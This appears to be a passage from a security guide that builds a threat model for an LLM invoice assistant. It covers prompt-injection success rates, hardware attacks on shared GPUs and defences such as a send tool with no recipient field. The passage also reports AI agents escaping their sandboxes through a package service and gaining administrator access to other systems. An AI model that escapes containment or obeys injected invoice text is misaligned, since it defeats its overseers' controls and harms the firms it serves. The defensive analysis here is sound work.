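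An average rate can therefore hide very different risks. The 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, attackers would break about 56% of scenarios within 200 tries. If the successes were instead concentrated in a few weak scenarios, nearly all the others would have held. A developer should ask for the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

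Independence doesn't affect the average number of victims. If a supplier sends one hostile invoice to each of 1,000 firms and 1% of the assistants obey it, ten firms lose data.

### What a test can establish

One successful attack disproves the claim that a model never follows instructions in an invoice, but a test with no successes is much weaker evidence for that claim. If the true success rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. So even the coding result for Opus 4.6, which had no successful attacks, can't rule out a rate of around 1% for that same attack, and it is very limited evidence of how the model would handle attacks in email.

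Collecting more cases narrows this statistical uncertainty, but only for attacks like those in the test. A determined attacker looks for an attack that the testers didn't try. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. Anderson's panel took the same view of break-in tests in 1972, and the finite-coverage lemma gives a reason why this view applies to trained models. Rowhammer protections and fixes for branch predictors passed their makers' tests before researchers designed attacks against them.

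Tests are more informative when they compare defences under the same conditions. The experiments in *Heads of Security* are good evidence that the gates resist this particular black-box attacker better than SecAlign does. A reviewer can use such a result only if the report states what the testers knew about the defence, what access and computing power they had, how many attempts they made and how many legitimate tasks the agent completed.

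The developer of the invoice assistant can test a check outside the model without finding wording that fools the model. They can assume the model has already been fooled and send forbidden tool calls straight to the check, with the wrong recipient, a missing trust label or an address copied from an invoice. If the check lets one through, the code has a bug or the policy has a gap, and the developer can fix it. Passing these tests doesn't prove the check correct, but a reviewer can also read its code and, if the code is small enough, prove that it follows the policy.

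## Writing the threat model: a worked example

A threat model records what a system protects, who might attack it, which components have to work, and what happens if one fails. It has to start with a precise description of the system, because nobody can check a claim about "the server" without knowing what runs there.

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant rents part of a server and runs GPT-OSS-20B on it with attention gates. Other customers' programs run on the same main processor and take turns on the same graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction and the IOMMU on. A small computer in the firm's office runs the policy check. It also holds the mailbox password, fetches the email, tracks trust labels as FIDES does, adds up the amounts and sends the total. The model on the rented server has two jobs. It plans the steps without seeing any email, and it reads the invoices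 one at a time and returns an amount for each.

### Assets

The total matters most, because the firm will pay its suppliers based on it. A late total would only be a nuisance. The mailbox comes next, since it holds messages from customers, staff and the bank. Its password is a separate asset, because a thief could use it to bypass the policy check. The settings on the office computer also need protection, because they contain the accountant's address, the list of suppliers and the policy.

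The system message is not on the list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to treat prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover. The message should therefore contain nothing that would cause harm if disclosed.

The developer can also shrink the list. If suppliers send their invoices to a separate address, the assistant needs only the password to that mailbox, and an attack on the assistant can't expose the rest of the firm's correspondence. Some suppliers will keep using the old address, so somebody will have to forward their invoices. The software must label these forwarded invoices as untrusted, even though they come from the owner's address. The rest of the example assumes the firm has made this change.

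### Attackers in order of priority

| Attacker | Access needed | Likely harm with the check in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender of email | The address that suppliers use | A wrong total |
| 2. Insider at the firm or the developer | An account that can change the settings | Totals sent to any address, weaker rules |
| 3. Host: the provider's administrators, or an intruder with their powers | Control of the rented server | Copies of every invoice, false amounts |
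| 4. Another tenant | A program on the same card or processor, and an attack that works on that hardware | A stopped card or leaked invoices; at worst, the same harm as the host |

The order is based on both access and harm, and a different firm might reasonably change it. Someone sending email does the least damage per attack but needs only to write a message, which anyone in the world can do as often as they like. An insider could do far more damage, but a small firm has few insiders and knows who they are. If a dozen people had administrator accounts, insiders would belong at the top.

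Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish outsiders who control content, such as emails and PDFs, from those who can query a model many times and learn from its answers. They add that one attacker can do both, as a supplier can here. The gated weights are public, so the supplier can practise on a private copy and send only the invoice that worked.

The attacks on memory chips and processors come last because they need code running on the right machine. A supplier could rent time from the same provider, but would still have to be placed on the assistant's server. The interposer attacks on enclaves need physical access, and would gain the host nothing here because the rented server has no enclave and an administrator can already read its memory with ordinary software. They would enter the ranking only if the developer paid for an enclave to keep the host out.

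The developer should also write down that the table leaves out anyone who tampers with the model or its software before download. Checking the publisher's signature on each download covers part of that risk.

### Trusted components and boundaries

Following *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the developer assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The developer trusts the office computer, including its software and settings, and the mail service that reports who sent each message. Everything on the rented server is untrusted.

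That includes the planner, which makes this threat model stricter than the one for FIDES. The guarantee in FIDES depends on a sound planner, and the host of the rented server could replace the planner with anything. The office computer therefore can't let the planner decide who receives an email, even when all the text the planner has seen is labeled trusted.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the model may attack the trusted software, which must therefore withstand hostile requests as an operating system's kernel must withstand hostile programs. The office computer should reject any message from the rented server that doesn't have the expected form. NVIDIA's driver didn't check values from the graphics card in this way, which is how GPUBreach got past the IOMMU.

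The developer can now state each boundary together with its enforcer:

- No email or model output can change who receives the total. The send tool on the office computer has no recipient field and takes the accountant's address from the settings.
- The outgoing message contains a number and fixed wording. The office computer fills in a template, and the model writes none of the text.
- No email or model output can change the settings. The model has no tool that writes to them, and the assistant keeps no notes from one month to the next.
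- Every invoice reaches the model marked as data. Software on the rented server sets the mark, so this holds only against people who don't control that server.

"The model ignores instructions in invoices" does not belong on this list, because its only enforcer is the model's training.

With these boundaries in place, an injected instruction can only falsify that supplier's own entry, much as an inflated bill would. It is harder to spot, though, because hidden text could make the model report €4,000 for an invoice that shows a human reader €400. Checking the invoice alone wouldn't reveal this, so the owner has to see the invoice and the extracted amount side by side.

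### The assumptions

Each row of the table states what the developer expects to happen or relies on, and what is left if that proves wrong.

| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence if it fails | Remaining control | Reopen the decision when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model will follow some injected instructions, but can return only a number | Trained attackers beat the gates in up to 10% of cases at medium effort and 36% at low effort; ordinary code checks the format | Text from an invoice reaches the planner | Send tool without a recipient field | The reading model gains a tool or may return text; the model or its effort setting changes |
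| Attackers know the design and can retry, so security rests on no secrets except passwords and keys | The gated weights are public; a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 independent attempts | A thief sends email as the firm | The separate mailbox limits what the thief can read; the owner can change the password | A password or key leaks; a new control depends on a secret |
| The send tool will receive false amounts, and purchase orders will expose most of them | In one benchmark, GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the instruction attacks but only about half of the data attacks; the developer can test the orders on past invoices | The accountant gets a wrong total | The owner's monthly review | A supplier bills without an order; the firm starts to pay automatically |
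| No other tenant flips bits in the card's memory | Weak: GPUThor gained administrator rights on an A6000 with error correction on | A tenant reads invoices, changes amounts or stops the card | Fixed recipient and order comparison, both on the office computer | Researchers publish a new attack; the provider changes the card or its settings |
| No other tenant reads the server's memory or prompts, if the provider installs processor fixes promptly and customers share no prompt cache | The provider's dated answers; researchers have repeatedly defeated earlier processor fixes | Invoices leak | The server holds no mailbox password | A new processor attack appears; the developer serves several firms from one cache |
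| The host can alter labels and read invoices, but will keep to its contract | No technical evidence | The host copies invoices or returns false amounts | Fixed recipient; order comparison | The provider reports a break-in or changes ownership |
| Only the owner can change the settings | The list of accounts on the office computer | The check enforces a bad policy and sends totals to the wrong address | A log on another machine, which insiders can't edit | Somebody with an account leaves; a new account appears |
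| Every outgoing message passes through the check | Only the office computer has the mailbox password; tests with forbidden tool calls | Data leaves by another route | The separate mailbox limits the loss | The developer adds a tool, a plug-in or a network service |

A recent incident shows why the last row needs attention. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards off, agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they escaped through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests for them. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The restriction on direct connections worked, but nobody had treated the package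 service as part of the boundary. A developer who lets the rented server fetch its own updates would open a similar route.

Two rows describe risks that the evidence can't reduce. The firm has only a contract to protect it from the host. It can accept that, pay for an enclave with the limits that TEE.fail exposed, or run the model on its own hardware. The row on bit flips is worse because it relies on an assumption that a published attack already contradicts. The developer has to either change the system or accept the risk explicitly.

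### A bad assumption and its correction

A first draft of the threat model might contain this sentence:

> Our model treats invoices as data, so a supplier cannot control the assistant.

It sounds like a boundary but names no enforcer except the model's training. "Control" could mean choosing a recipient or inflating an amount, and only one of those is impossible in this design. The sentence also gives a reviewer nothing to test and no reason ever to look at it again. A corrected version is longer:

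> Any supplier can send text that makes the reading model return a wrong amount. In its designers' tests, a trained attacker beat the model in 10% of cases with the model running at medium effort, and we expect determined attackers to succeed more often. The model has no tools, and the office computer accepts only a number from it, so the text cannot change who receives the total. A wrong amount will reach the accountant unless a check against the purchase orders or the owner's review catches it. We will review this entry if the reading model gains a tool, returns text or runs at low effort.

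If the test result were much worse, say a 60% success rate, the developer would have to change one number in the corrected sentence, and its promise about the recipient would still hold, whereas the original sentence would be false. David C similarly advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk.

### Error correction, shared hardware and the send tool

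Error correction uses a little memory and slows the card slightly, and on an A6000 it lets a hostile tenant stop everyone's work by forcing resets. Without it, though, a flipped bit can falsify a result with no error message. A late total would harm this firm much less than a wrong one, so error correction should stay on. A service that can't tolerate outages has more reason to worry about resets, but turning off error correction would only replace visible failures with undetected errors, so that service should move to a card that no stranger can use.

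Dedicated hardware removes the other tenants from the threat model, whatever attack they might have used. The developer no longer has to follow each new result on memory chips or branch predictors to know whether another tenant can exploit it. But dedicated hardware costs more, and it doesn't protect against email senders or the host, who rank higher as threats. A firm with a small budget would usually benefit more from checking amounts against purchase orders.

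Because the assistant runs for only a few minutes once a month, the developer can rent a whole server for an hour instead of part of one all year. The rental has to reserve both the main processor and the card, since a provider might reserve one and share the other. Renting a whole server for an assistant that answered email all day would cost much more, so its developer might prefer a shared server with a different card. Researchers have found no bit flips on several newer types of card, although that is weaker protection than not sharing the server.

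The assistant could have kept a general send tool, with the owner approving each message. It could then answer a supplier's question or write to a new accountant, and an attentive owner would probably notice a strange recipient. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts people as a weak link. A user may accept a request without understanding it, an administrator may write too loose a policy, and a developer may introduce a bug into the check. The approval screen may also repeat the model's mistake, as it did when programming agents mistook a stranger for a project's maintainer.

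Removing the general tool gives the same protection however tired the owner is, but the assistant can then do nothing else with email. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a task whose recipient hardly ever changes, but not for an assistant that is supposed to handle correspondence.

Approval is more useful for the amounts, because no fixed rule can check whether a supplier did the extra work it billed for. The owner could look at one screen a month showing each invoice, the amount the model extracted and the amount in the purchase order. The office computer should build this screen and include no explanation from the model.

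### Comparison with published guidance

The closest published match is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which also starts from an email assistant. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it changes something or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

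The original invoice assistant had all three. If an email assistant must read strangers' messages and private data, Meta's remedy is to let it write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The send tool without a recipient field follows the first option. Because the agent can't choose the recipient, the tool also satisfies the rule whether the planner and the reading model count as one agent or two.

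But an assistant can satisfy the rule and still send a false total. Meta considers misinformation in an agent's answer one of the less serious results of prompt injection and does not cover it in the rule. A false total would be serious for a firm that pays its suppliers from that answer. Meta also warns that users may confirm actions blindly and that the rule does not replace limits on an agent's permissions.

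British guidance leads to much the same design. David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier is only entitled to send the firm a bill, and the reading model can only return the amount of a bill. David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may expose them. This helps less against a supplier who practises on a private copy of the model. A log of amounts that don't match the purchase orders is more likely to reveal fraud.

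The NCSC went further in May 2026, when it told organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Nobody fully understands the model in this example, but its only outward action is to email a number. The owner can understand that action, and the office computer can contain it.

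*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and four other agencies, sets a stricter standard. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. By that standard, the firm should not deploy an assistant with access to its whole mailbox. The version with a separate mailbox and a fixed recipient comes much closer to meeting the standard, provided that a person makes the payments. Invoices still reveal what the firm buys and at what price, so a firm that considers that sensitive should either run the model on its own machines or do without it.

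One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits the agent's powers, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's identity. The agencies therefore want permission checks at every call, agents that cannot change their own privileges, and logs that agents cannot write to. The office computer can meet all three requirements by rereading the settings before each email and sending its log to another machine.

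The agencies also recommend an instruction hierarchy, injection filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against the policy. These may stop some attacks. But the second agent is presumably another model that the right wording could fool, so none of them belongs in the table's column of remaining controls.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, bases its main advice on the same assumption as the table's first row. In its 2026 list, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. Prompt injection is first on the list for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP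 says fewer clear cases become public because teams work hard to prevent it. That may be right, but the count could also be low because prompt injection has so far done less damage than experts feared.

The incident record supports other rows of the table better. OWASP found that misinformation, which includes honest mistakes by the model, is among the most frequent causes of recorded incidents. The purchase orders may therefore catch more misread invoices than fraudulent ones. "Excessive agency", meaning that an agent has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly. OWASP recommends cutting tools, their functions and their permissions, as the separate mailbox and the narrow send tool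 do. Its earlier list for agents also recommends limiting independence. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls the principle "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires.

NIST has published less to compare with so far. It plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI system, including single agents, but as of October 2026 the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) NIST also asked for views on agent security, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

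The British advice is also provisional. On August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim recommendations on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace them. The developer should add the publication of that guidance, and of NIST's controls for single agents, to the events that reopen the threat model.
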